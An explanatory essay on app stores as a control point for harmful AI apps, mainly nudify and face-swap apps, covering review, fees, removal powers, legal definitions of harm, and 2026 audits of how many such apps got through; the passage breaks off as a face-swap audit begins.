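# Mobile app stores as a control point for harmful AI apps

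## What an app store controls and why it might stop harmful AI apps

An app store is an online shop where phone owners find, install, pay for and update software. Outside mainland China, most smartphones get their apps from Apple's App Store, on iPhones, or Google Play, on phones that run Google's Android system. Apple and Google each write rules for the apps in their stores, check apps against those rules, and remove some that break them.

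Because so many people get their apps from Apple's and Google's stores, lawmakers, campaigners and journalists often ask the two companies to keep out AI apps that hurt people. The standard example is the nudify app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. When the photo shows a real, identifiable adult who has not consented, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. Apps that use the appeal of AI to defraud buyers prompt similar demands, as do general chatbots when some of their many uses are harmful. How much the stores could do about these apps depends on what they see and control as an app passes from its developer to a user's phone.

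### From developer account to store listing

A developer starts by opening an account. Apple checks the real-world identity of the person or business behind it, then issues a certificate, a digital credential the developer uses to sign each app. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, an iPhone runs only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. Apple therefore has an identity on record for the developer of every app in its store, and can cut a developer off by cancelling the certificate. It ended more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse in 2025, according to the Apple developer news page that opens with *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Google also keeps developer accounts. Under its *Enforcement Process*, when Google ends one account, it also ends related accounts and any new account the same developer tries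 to open.

Android and the iPhone differ in code signing. Android users can install apps from outside Google Play (sideloading), and most of Google's powers over a developer concern the app's place in Play. The iPhone itself enforces Apple's control, so most users in most countries can ordinarily install only apps that Apple has approved. Competition regulators have forced exceptions. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* allow app stores run by other companies in the EU and Japan, and downloads from developers' own websites in the EU, though Apple still puts those apps through a reduced check called notarization. Brazil won a similar exception in 2026.

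The developer then submits the app to Apple with a description, screenshots, keywords and answers to a questionnaire that Apple uses to determine an age rating. Apple asks for a working demo account if the app has a login, and it asks the developer to keep its servers running during the review. In AI apps, the model that makes the images or writes the replies often runs on those servers and not on the phone, so a reviewer sees whatever the server returns that day.

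App review is the set of automated and human checks on submitted apps. Apple combines malware scans with human reviewers and, according to Apple's *App Review*, reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours. Apple (2026) counted more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected over 2 million of them, including some 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Much of this rejection, which affects more than a fifth of submissions, is quality control. Over 40% of the unresolved issues that Apple's reviewers raise concern completeness, such as crashes, placeholder text and missing information. Apple also reports having stopped about 150,000 apps with "safety issues" in 2025, which is a more relevant figure for harmful apps, but it gave no breakdown by type of harm.

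Google says it relies more on automation. Its models remove clear violations on their own and send cases that depend on context to human analysts, whose decisions help train the models. Besides the app itself, Google considers the developer's past violations, third-party code in the app, and outside reports.

The store keeps some control over an approved app's page. Apple caps app names at 30 characters, can change keywords it finds inappropriate, and may move an app to a different category. Since November 16, 2026, its age rating questionnaire has also covered dating and relationship features, which include virtual companions that engage a user in sexual or romantic content. If the developer answers "yes", the app is rated at least 18+. The rating's accuracy therefore depends on the developer's honesty and Apple's checking.

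Both companies also rank search results, choose which apps to feature, and sell advertising space in their stores, so they can limit an app's reach without banning it. When Google gives an app what it calls limited visibility, the app is harder to find in Play, but anyone with a direct link can still install it. A store's search results and ads can also lead people to nudify apps they would not have found otherwise.

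### Payment and the stores' share

Many AI apps make money by selling subscriptions or packs of image credits. When users buy these through the store's own payment system, the store processes each sale, can halt sales, and keeps a commission. For years the headline rate was 30% at both Apple and Google, but regulators and courts have since pushed it down in some places. Apple (2026) set new EU rates from October 1, 2026, and Google's *Service fees* lists the rates introduced on June 30, 2026 for the US, the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

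| How the user pays | Apple, standard (reduced) | Google, standard (reduced) |
|---|---|---|
| US, store's own payment system | 30% (15%) | 25% on new installs, 30% on older ones (15%) |
| US, link to the developer's website | nothing at present | 20% (10%) |
| EU, store's own payment system | 26% (15%) | 25% on new installs, 30% on older ones (15%) |
| EU, another payment system inside the app | 20% (10%) | 20% on new installs, 25% on older ones (10%) |
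| EU, link to the developer's website | 15% (10%) | 20% (10%) |

Google's figures for its own payment system include a 5% billing fee. An install counts as "new" if the app was first downloaded or first updated from Play on or after June 30, 2026. Most developers who pay any commission qualify for reduced rates. Apple's App Store Small Business Program offers a 15% commission to developers who made up to $1 million in the previous year. Google applies its lower rate to a developer's first $1 million each year and to automatically renewing subscriptions.

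AppleInsider's *Apple's App Store in China gets lower 25% commission to appease regulators* reported that in March 2026 Apple cut its commission in China to 25%, or 12% for small developers. In Taiwan, Apple has charged 26% since October 31. Google scheduled its new rates to start on September 30, 2026 in Australia and Japan, on December 31 in South Korea, and in September 2027 in the rest of the world. Until the new rates start in a country, the older 30% and 15% rates apply there.

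Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) explains that Apple currently charges no fee when US users follow a link and pay on a developer's website. The zero in the table may change, because the Supreme Court will hear Apple's dispute over the fee with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, on January 11, 2027.

These rates give the stores a financial stake in the apps they police. If a large developer sells a $10 pack of image credits to a new user in the US, Apple keeps $3 and Google $2.50, whatever the user does with the credits. For a small developer, the cut is $1.50 at either store. Most apps bring in no commission (97% of developers on Google Play pay no fee), so the conflict of interest is confined to apps that sell something, including paid nudify apps.

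### Updates, removal and disabling

Apple reviews every update as well as every new app, and developers must describe each change specifically. Apple also forbids hidden or dormant features. In October 2026 it restated that ban with nudify apps in mind, naming bait-and-switch apps, which show reviewers a harmless version and users a different one. When Google rejects an update, the earlier version stays available in Play.

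A store can act against an app that people already have in two ways, and the word "removed" is often used for both. It can take down the listing, which stops new downloads, or it can disable the app, so that copies already on phones stop working.

In January 2025, Apple removed TikTok's App Store listing in the US because a US law required it to stop distributing apps from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. According to Apple's notice, which iClarified (2026) reproduced, people in the US who already had ByteDance's apps could keep them but could not update them, buy anything in them, download them again after deleting them, or move them to a new phone.

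Google has a similar series of graded steps, none of which deletes an app from users' phones. Removal takes the listing down until the developer submits a compliant version, and may interrupt purchases in the meantime. Suspension is harsher. It ends all in-app purchases and counts as a strike, and a developer with several strikes can lose their account. Google can also withdraw an app from particular countries, where existing users keep their copies but receive no more updates.

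Both companies have separate means of disabling apps already installed on phones. ITPro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'* reported that early iPhone software regularly checked a list of banned apps and would disable any it found. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, said the company "would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull". Apple can also revoke a developer's certificate. It did this to Hermit, spyware that reached iPhones through a programme meant for companies' in-house apps, and iDrop News' *Apple Throws Kill Switch on ‘Hermit’ Spyware App* reported that installed copies stopped working. iDrop News' *Can Apple Delete TikTok and Other Apps From Your iPhone?* reported no known case of an App Store app that had yet needed to be disabled in this way.

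Google intervenes on users' phones far more routinely. Its Play Protect service scans about 200 billion apps a day, wherever they came from, according to Google's *On-device protections*. It deletes the most harmful apps and disables less severe cases, though the phone's owner can switch a disabled app back on.

In practice, stores usually punish content violations by removing the app's listing, and they disable installed copies mainly when the app is malware or spyware. Disabling works against apps that attack the phone's owner, who will be glad to lose them. But a nudify app harms someone else, and the phone's owner wants it to work, so many owners would presumably re-enable it if they could. If the store removes only the listing, installed copies can keep producing images as long as the developer's server responds.

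### Kraakman's conditions

A chokepoint is an intermediary that many users or sellers must pass through, so a rule applied there reaches all of them. App stores appeal to regulators because hundreds of developers in dozens of countries are hard to pursue, while Apple and Google have known addresses, legal staff and a lot to lose.

The question of whether the law should put pressure on a party like an app store is older than the smartphone. In *Gatekeepers*, the American legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who could prevent a wrong but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. Examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers without legal status. A "gatekeeper" in this sense is a private party whom the law makes responsible for stopping others' wrongs. The EU's Digital Markets Act later used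 the word differently, to mean a very large platform under special competition duties.

Kraakman's case for third-party liability depends on four conditions. Penalties aimed directly at the wrongdoers must be inadequate. The third party must lack sufficient reasons of its own to intervene. It must be able to stop the wrongdoing reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives they have. And the law must be able to make it do so at a reasonable cost.

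Direct penalties look weak against fake nudes, because the people making them are numerous and the apps' developers may live abroad. Yet Apple checks developers' identities, so a prosecutor can start with the named person or company behind each app in its store. Apple also has mixed incentives to remove harmful apps, since a scandal would hurt the App Store's reputation for safety but Apple earns a commission on sales. How reliably a store can prevent harm depends on what users do after it blocks an app. Reviewers will also reject some harmless apps by mistake, which hurts developers and users more than the stores.

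### The argument in four premises

Kraakman was writing about legal liability. Much of the pressure on Apple and Google asks them to act voluntarily, under rules they already have, so the case for using the stores against harmful AI apps needs a slightly wider form:

1. Reach: blocking a tool at the store lowers its total use.
2. Detection: the store can tell harmful apps from harmless ones.
3. Willingness: the store will act on what it finds, even against profitable apps.
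4. Acceptable cost: the power this requires does less harm than it prevents.

If all four conditions hold for a kind of app, the stores are a sensible place to stop it. They might hold for nudify apps but not for chatbots, or the reverse, so evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another.

Displacement is the main threat to the Reach premise. People who cannot find a nudify app in the store may use a website, a sideloaded copy or a chatbot that makes the same picture. Apple tells developers whose apps do not suit the store that there is "always the open Internet". A fall in store downloads is therefore weak evidence that fewer people use these tools. Better evidence would compare total use of a tool, from every source, before and after a block. The premise can survive some displacement, since total use would still fall a good deal if half the blocked users gave up, but it fails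 if nearly all of them move elsewhere.

Reviewers can miss harmful apps, as audits would show if they kept finding nudify apps on sale. Reviewers can also reject lawful photo editors, an error that is easier to overlook and could be large at this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless submissions. At Apple's 2025 volume, that would mean roughly 90,000 wrong flags a year, compared with the 150,000 apps the company reports stopping for safety reasons. A filter that sounds accurate may therefore still wrongly flag many submissions. The problem is hardest for dual-use apps such as face swappers, where the same feature can make a birthday joke or an abusive image.

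An app store's willingness to stop harmful AI apps should be judged by what it does. Evidence against it would include leaving apps up after someone reported them, selling ads on searches for nudify tools, or showing a famous company patience that a small developer would never get. Acting promptly against a high-earning app, before any journalist or senator had complained, would be good evidence that the store is willing.

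The last premise, Acceptable cost, is the hardest to measure. The same power that lets Apple block a nudify app also lets it block a competitor's app, a political app, or an app that a government dislikes. Apple has wide discretion in using this power. In its guidelines, it reserves the right to reject whatever it believes is "over the line", and it defines the line with a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". Wrongful removals, government orders that use the store to suppress lawful apps, and safety rules that also protect Apple's commission would all weigh against this premise.

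Reach and Acceptable cost also conflict. Blocking an app at the store is most effective where phone owners have no other way to install software, and competition regulators in the EU, Japan and Brazil have set out to give them alternatives.

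## Which AI apps count as harmful

Before a store can meet the Detection premise, someone has to define "harmful", and the companies and legislatures that have tried look at different things. Four tests recur in their rules:

- Marketing: how the developer advertises the app.
- Intent: what the developer made it for.
- Function: what the app can do, whatever the developer wanted.
- Use: what people mostly do with it.

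A typical nudify app fails all four tests. Its developer built it to make naked pictures and advertises it that way, it does make them, and its customers want little else. Dual-use apps are harder to classify because they can fail one test and pass the others, so whether they stay in the store depends on which test is used.

### Where each test appears

Google Play's *Inappropriate Content* policy bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even when the developer labels them as pranks. A developer who advertises an X-ray camera therefore breaks the rule even if the camera does nothing. Aquino (2026) confirmed in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that Google acts against apps advertised as nudifiers on any platform, whether or not they work. Apple can also remove fake undressing apps under its honesty rules, which treat advertising a feature the app lacks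 as grounds for removal, even if the ads run outside the App Store.

This test is easy to apply because a reviewer can read an ad without generating any images. But it catches only developers who openly advertise the harmful use, and they may do so where the reviewer isn't looking. iDrop News' *Apple Is Losing the Battle against Deepfake AI Image Apps* described an app that called itself an "art generator" in the App Store while its Instagram ads offered to "undress any girl for free".

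England and Wales chose an intent test. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of purported intimate images. These are, roughly, fake intimate pictures that look like photographs or films of a real person. The definition comes from a 2025 statute. The part of that statute headed *Other provision about use of, or access to, data* also made it a crime to intentionally create such an image without the person's consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the new offence as a "ban on nudification tools", but the offence is narrower because it covers only things made, adapted, supplied or offered "for use as" a generator.

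*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026; CSAM is child sexual abuse material) classes English law as intent-based. On the paper's reading, the law covers tools made for the purpose of producing abusive images, but not tools that merely could produce them. Texas law is narrower because it applies only where abuse is the developer's "sole intent", so it seems to exclude developers who have any other purpose.

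The intent test protects the maker of an ordinary photo editor, but intent can be hard to prove. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet in England and Wales or the US, and they expect future cases to rely on context, such as how the maker advertised a tool, where it circulated, and what prompts or file names turn up on a seized device. Some apps contain evidence of intent themselves. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of apps that posed as language tutors and workout coaches but had preset scenes, including one called "bedroom rape". An app with a blank prompt box and a cheerful name provides much less evidence of its developer's intent.

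Minnesota's law, HF 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, does not require intent. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture with it or nudifying one for them, according to the Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The law defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part is that person's.

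According to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the law exempts tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill in directing and controlling the output. Digital painting software should therefore be exempt, but a one-tap undressing button is not.

A function test does not require proof of motive, and developers cannot avoid it through careful advertising. But it can be too broad. Minnesota's definition of "nudify" does not depend on consent, so an adult who makes a fake nude of themselves appears to be doing what the law forbids services to allow.

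Apple has judged apps that carry users' own content by how people use them. As of April 2026, its guideline 1.2 barred apps that "end up being used primarily for" pornography or the "objectification of real people", among other things, and let Apple remove them without notice. Under this wording, Apple can remove an app even if its developer meant no harm and advertised it honestly. Apple had lengthened the list of barred uses in February, as MacTech's *Apple updates its App Review Guidelines with expanded list of apps* (2026) reported.

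How people use an app arguably matters most, since the harm comes from that use, but it is also what outsiders see least. Users' requests and the resulting pictures are stored on the developer's servers, and a reviewer with a demo account sees only their own requests and pictures.

### The stores' content rules after October 2026

Apple's guideline 1.1.4 makes fewer distinctions than any of the statutes. It bans all pornography, regardless of consent. Apple defines pornography as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to stimulate "erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings". Apple's reviewers have an easier job than prosecutors because they don't have to work out whether the woman in a picture is real, identifiable or willing.

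Apple has described the scope of this ban in two ways. In July 2026 it told MacRumors (2026) that it had always prohibited apps "designed to" generate, distribute or consume pornography, which is close to a test of the developer's intent. In an October statement that Tsai reproduces, the ban covers apps that "generate nudity or sexually explicit imagery", which is a test of what the app does. An unfiltered photo editor that a few people abuse would be allowed under the July wording but banned under the October wording. Read literally, 1.1.4 does not cover an AI picture that strips a colleague down to their underwear, because the picture displays no sexual organs.

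On October 16, 2026, Apple added nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) to the problems named in guideline 1.2, its rule on user-generated content. The April version began with a warning about problems "ranging from intellectual property infringement to anonymous bullying". The new version also applies to any app that lets users "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content", and it mentions "AI content creation apps", so the maker of an image generator can no longer argue that the rule is only for social networks. Apple had already added the duty to remove offending user content in June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies.

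Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that Apple's summary of the October change doesn't quite match the guideline itself. According to the summary, apps must "proactively prevent and remove" NCII. The guideline includes NCII among several "particular challenges" and then lists four safeguards that Apple already required: a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Developers who lack appropriate safeguards, or who don't fix a violation after notice, "may be considered in violation" of Apple's code of conduct. The guideline thus describes a duty to take precautions against NCII rather than a duty to prevent it.

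Those precautions suit a social network better than an image generator. On a social network, the person in a fake nude may see it and report it. A nudify app sends the picture straight to one user's phone, and the person in the picture probably doesn't have the app, so reporting and blocking don't help them. Only the filter could protect them, but Apple describes it as a filter on what users post, and people can use a nudify app without posting anything.

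Google's *User Generated Content* policy covers material that at least some of an app's other users can see. A separate policy on AI-generated content makes developers responsible for what their chatbots and image generators produce, even in private. Its listed violations include "non-consensual deepfake sexual material" and AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". The AI policy doesn't cover productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts.

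Google has also told developers that its reviewers need test accounts that reach every AI feature, including paid and region-locked ones (Aquino, August 2026). Developers should also keep records showing that the underlying model refuses requests to "nudify" or "undress" someone. Aquino advised them not to rely on the model's own filters and to test indirect prompts, such as one for a beach scene in which clothes have vanished. Google says it also tests apps repeatedly after approval.

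So both companies now judge developers partly on their precautions, which none of the four tests measures. This makes sense for dual-use apps, because a good filter can make an otherwise unacceptable feature acceptable. The difficulty is that the reviewer decides how much precaution is enough.

Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review at Apple and wrote its guidelines, says they were deliberately vague. Tsai quotes him as saying that reviewers needed room to judge new kinds of apps, without a rulebook that bad actors could "lawyer around". Shoemaker now thinks the vagueness has become a trap for developers. The example is an AI photo developer whose account Apple closed for manipulative or misleading behaviour, in a letter that named no app, version, date or screenshot. Shoemaker believes the developer did none of the things on Apple's own list of such behaviour. This is one side of a dispute,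 but errors of this kind are to be expected when a vague rule carries a severe penalty.

### Five hard cases

The table shows the result of each test for five kinds of app. The function column uses Minnesota's definition, and the entries are judgments about a typical app of each kind.

| App | Marketing | Intent | Function | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap app with no filter | passes if the ads are innocent | probably passes | fails | may well fail |
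| Virtual clothes-fitting app | passes | passes | depends on the clothes | passes |
| Photo editor with generative fill | passes | passes | fails if the fill can produce nudity | passes |
| Text chatbot modelled on a real person | depends on the ads | fails if made for sexual chat | passes | depends on the users |
| General assistant that usually refuses | passes | passes | fails on a strict reading | passes |

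Whether a face-swap app counts as harmful can depend on the definition used. If a user puts a classmate's face on a performer in a pornographic video, the app has probably "nudified" the classmate under Minnesota's definition, even though the performer was already naked. The comparison is with an original picture of the identifiable person, here the classmate, and the video shows an intimate part that the picture did not. The intent test is much weaker here, because a missing filter might mean that the developer wanted abusive customers or only that the developer was lazy.

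A clothes-fitting app takes a customer's photo and draws a new garment on it. The app passes every test if it offers only coats and jumpers, but swimwear and lingerie are harder to judge. A user can upload a photo of someone else and dress them in underwear. Minnesota's law probably doesn't cover this if the underwear hides the person's intimate parts, even though they might find the picture as degrading as a nude one. If the developer lets users describe a garment in their own words, someone will type "a transparent dress", and the app becomes a nudify app even though its name, ads and purpose haven't changed.

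Generative fill lets a user select part of a photo and type what should replace it. Most people use it to remove strangers and litter. In an editor that includes it, Minnesota's skill exception applies to the manual retouching tools but not to generative fill, since retouching a body by hand takes skill and typing a phrase does not. Google's policy is also ambiguous. It excludes AI that improves an existing feature, which generative fill looks like, but it covers image-to-image apps.

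The nudification laws do not cover a chatbot modelled on a real person, such as a former partner, if it produces only text. England's definition is limited to material that looks like a photograph or film, and Minnesota's is limited to images and videos. Apple's guideline 1.1.4 also covers explicit "descriptions", so sexually explicit chat breaks it. Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people" might also apply. Apple would probably accept a chatbot that is romantic but not explicit if it had an adult age rating. The person it imitates may still object to the imitation itself, and rules against sexual content are poorly suited to that complaint.

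Whether a general assistant counts as harmful can depend on whether a rule measures the share of abusive uses or their number. Suppose a popular assistant receives a million requests a year to undress someone and refuses 99% of them. It still makes 10,000 fake nudes. A nudify app with 2,000 customers, each making one picture, makes 2,000. The nudify app is far worse by share of use, but the assistant has more victims. Apple's phrase "used primarily for" suggests a test based on share, which will always favour the biggest and most general apps. On a strict reading of Minnesota's law, a single fake nude is enough for a violation, although a court might decide that a company does not "allow" what its filter usually blocks.

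### Why nudification is hard to test for

A reviewer applying a function test has to find out what an app can do. Mai and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. In one of their scenarios, an app store tries to separate nudification services from general image editors.

Nudify apps are hard to single out because nudification doesn't require any technique unique to it. Inpainting, which replaces part of a picture with generated content, can also remove a stranger from a holiday photo. Face swapping has harmless uses too, as does style transfer, which redraws a picture in a different style. A clothes-fitting app might erase a customer's shirt and generate another garment in its place. A nudify app performs the same operation with a different instruction, so a reviewer can't tell the two apps apart from a list of their features.

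Testing an app's parts separately doesn't establish whether the app is harmful either. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that inpainting can restore a model's ability to draw nudity after its developers thought they had removed it. They also describe SafeGen-Bench, a set of tests for video generators that pairs text and images that are each harmless alone but likely to produce something harmful together. In another of their examples, someone combines an ordinary inpainting model with a LoRA, a small add-on file that specialises the model in one person, though neither file is a nudify tool by itself.

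Another way to test an app is to upload a photo and request a nude. Researchers who tried this on 155 face-swap services found that 70% complied. But every positive result creates a new fake nude, and making one without the person's consent is a crime in England and Wales. Testers could presumably use photos of consenting adults, but that wouldn't show how the app treats a photo of a 15-year-old, which stores should want to know. Children can't consent, and a tester whose request produced a nude of a child could have committed a serious offence. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act lets the government authorise organisations to run such tests with images of adults or children, but the scheme isn't operating yet. The US has no equivalent.

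Reviewers can check an app without generating images by looking for developers who advertise abuse. But this marketing test misses many of the tools people use to make fake nudes, which aren't advertised that way. Reviewers could also inspect the model itself. In one method, researchers feed random noise through a model and its add-on, then use the model's internal activity to identify add-ons specialised for child abuse images. This requires the model's files, which reviewers don't get in an ordinary app review if the files stay on the developer's server.

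Mai and colleagues suggest two measurements that could replace a yes-or-no verdict. Propensity is how readily a model makes abusive images relative to other content. It would distinguish an assistant that wrongly complies with one request in a hundred from an app that never refuses. Uplift is how much a tool adds to what abusers could already do. An unfiltered photo editor would provide almost no uplift if ten others like it were already available, though the person pictured would still be harmed. Stores can't use either measurement yet, because work on propensity has concentrated on language models and researchers can't easily run trials of uplift when the outcome they want to measure is a crime.

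### The case for banning face-swap apps, and the case against

A store that can't reliably sort face-swap apps could remove them all. The main argument for this comes from Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor and leading expert on manipulated images. In 2024, iDrop News quoted him as saying that "the vast majority of use cases" for face-swap deepfakes is nonconsensual sexual imagery. If he is right, the whole category fails the use test, and a ban would prevent a lot of abuse while blocking some harmless uses.

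404 Media reporter Emanuel Maiberg suggested that a blanket ban might be the only solution. Maiberg had tested one face-swap app and made a convincing pornographic deepfake from an ordinary snapshot in under five minutes.

iDrop News favoured a ban too, but it also listed safeguards that developers could adopt. An app could accept only the user's own face, captured live by the selfie camera, or it could refuse to make adult videos. The selfie rule protects other people's faces well, though it also ends the practice of putting a friend's face on a film star. Refusing adult videos costs ordinary users almost nothing, and the filter only has to recognise nudity, without knowing who anyone is. A filter that blocks only famous faces would be much weaker. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier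 studies.

The case against a ban starts with Farid's claim, which is an expert's judgment, not a count. The 70% result doesn't confirm it, because that audit tested what the services would do when asked and didn't measure what their users ask for. Farid was also talking about face-swap deepfakes in general, and people who want pornography may favour websites over store apps.

A fair ban would also be hard to define. Photo editors and general assistants can swap faces too, so a rule against "face-swap apps" would remove apps from small developers who sell only that feature and spare those from large developers who bundle it with others. If a simple nudity filter stops most of the abuse, a ban would add little.

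Legislative bans also raise free speech issues. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* noted that the state's law may face a First Amendment challenge because it regulates access to software instead of unlawful conduct. The ACLU of Minnesota nonetheless supports the law on its *HF 1606* (2026) page. Because Apple and Google are private companies, the First Amendment doesn't stop them from banning face-swap apps, and they could go further than Minnesota.

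Whether face-swap apps should count as harmful depends largely on what share of face swaps are abusive and what share of those a filter would stop. Developers are best placed to supply both numbers. Google already wants records of how their models handle test prompts, and it could also request counts of what real users tried to make and how often the filter blocked them.

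## How many nudify apps the stores have let through

Apple and Google don't publish how many nudify apps they reject, so outsiders can only test the apps that got through. In 2026 a campaign group ran three such tests, and two university teams ran their own studies. They found well over a hundred apps that could undress a person in a photo, at least down to a bikini, and few of these apps advertised it. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the stores' image apps can do this, or how often users ask for it.

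### What store searches turned up

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) published the first count on January 27, 2026, in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. TTP is the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). TTP searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that CNBC had shared.

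The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. If an app edited images or made videos, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a naked woman's body. They didn't pay for any features, and if an app had no free ones, they judged it by the templates on its home screen.

TTP counted 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, although TTP wrote "more than 100" in its next report. The count includes apps that undressed people only as far as a bikini or "other minimal clothing".

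Some of the 64 apps had little purpose other than making nudes. Bodiva, an iPhone app with just over 10,000 downloads, had a template called "Show Off Body" that made the woman in the photo naked with one tap. Others look more like the work of careless developers. AI Dress Up, a clothes-fitting app with more than 10 million downloads, detected that it had made a nude, blurred the picture and displayed an adult-content warning, then offered a "tap to view" button. Its Polish developer agreed that the app shouldn't do this and released a stricter Android version within days. WonderSnap, a dance-video app, removed a woman's top on Android but blocked the same request on the iPhone, so testing an app from one store doesn't show how the other store's version behaves.

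Apple and Google both asked for the list. Apple said it removed 28 apps (TTP counted 27) and warned other developers that their apps could be removed too. Google removed 31. Each company took down a little over half of the apps TTP had found in its store.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how people reach these apps. Using new accounts, the researchers searched each store for seven terms, including "deepnude", "face swap" and "adult AI", and tested the top ten results for each term. The App Store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 could undress women. Google Play returned 49, of which 20 could.

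In three of the seven App Store searches, the first result was a paid ad for a nudify app. On Google Play, two searches brought up a row of sponsored apps, including Magic AI, which had a template called "AI remove clothes" and another for generating "forced sex" from a portrait. Apple's search suggestions also led TTP to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two. For example, typing "AI NS" into the App Store produced the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw".

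Selling ads on such searches is evidence against the Willingness premise, but it doesn't show that anyone at Apple or Google chose to promote these apps. Advertisers bid for placement on the App Store and pick keywords on Google Play. But both companies have rules against sexual ads, and neither enforced them here.

Apple removed 15 apps after the April report and Google removed seven. Some developers had also changed their apps since January. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart had produced nudes in the first round of tests but now produced only bikini pictures. This kind of change is useful for a dual-use app because it stops the nudes without taking the app away from its ordinary users. TTP still counted the three as violations, arguing that a bikini picture made without consent objectifies the woman in it.

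### What a 13-year-old's account could download

For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 19, 2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, two in each store. In each store, one account had parental controls, which limited the boy to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a linked parent account to approve every download and purchase.

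All four accounts searched for the same 14 terms, and the researchers tested the first 15 results for each. By then, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple had also blocked "AI NSFW". The remaining terms were mostly bland, such as "AI photo editor", "AI try on" and "AI kiss", but they still led TTP to 135 different apps that could digitally undress someone. Blocking the obvious terms keeps a store from directing people to nudify apps by name, but it does little about those that appear in ordinary searches.

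EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) broke the total down by account:

| Store | Without parental controls | With parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| App Store | 61 apps | 24 apps |
| Google Play | 47 apps | 51 apps |

Apple's controls cut the number of these apps the boy could download by more than half, while Google's made no visible difference. TTP's summary, that he could download dozens whether or not the controls were on, is accurate but unfair to Apple.

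The researchers, acting as the parent, approved each download that the app's rating allowed, so a more suspicious parent might have stopped some of them. But when the boy's account later bought paid features with gift cards, the parent account received no alert. Apple told TTP that those purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

By September 28, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six. The copies on the test phones kept working, as one would expect when a store removes a listing without disabling the app. TTP asked Apple for comment around October 13, two weeks after those removals, so Apple had apparently found some of the apps without TTP's list. Google said that it then suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms.

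### Ratings that rest on the developer's word

Parental controls rely on age ratings, and in its April tests, TTP found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. Google spokesperson Dan Jackson replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play. Google Play's ratings, like Apple's, still depend on what developers say about their apps.

The same app often has very different ratings in the two stores. In January, RemakeFace was open to all ages on Google Play but restricted to 17 and over on the App Store, while DreamFace was rated 13+ on Google Play and 9+ on the App Store. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Few barriers preventing kids from accessing adult-rated apps* had criticized both stores for incoherent ratings and inconsistent enforcement before nudify apps became a public issue.

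Some of the errors were visible without using the apps to generate an image. 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Guardian's coverage, describes a face-swap app rated for ages four and up whose advertising image showed a woman performing oral sex.

Other developers may not know what their own apps can do. A small Tokyo developer offered a chat and photo-editing app that sent images to a model run by Elon Musk's company xAI. When TTP reported that the app would make a woman topless, the developer said it had "no idea" the model could produce such pictures, tightened the filter and raised the app's rating from 16+ to 18+. The maker of Videa, another app in the April report, said it planned to raise its rating from "Everyone" to 18+. An honest developer can fill in the questionnaire wrongly, and these two reconsidered their ratings only after TTP contacted them. Wrong ratings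 also limit what lawmakers can achieve by making stores check users' ages, since a verified 13-year-old would still see any app rated 13+.

### The face-swap audit

TTP's researchers chose their search terms to find harmful apps. The Cornell and Georgetown audit behind the 70% figure for face-swap services was more systematic, because its researchers chose one kind of app in advance and tested every eligible app the same way. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched both stores for "face swap" and kept every result except the ads, which gave them 420 apps.

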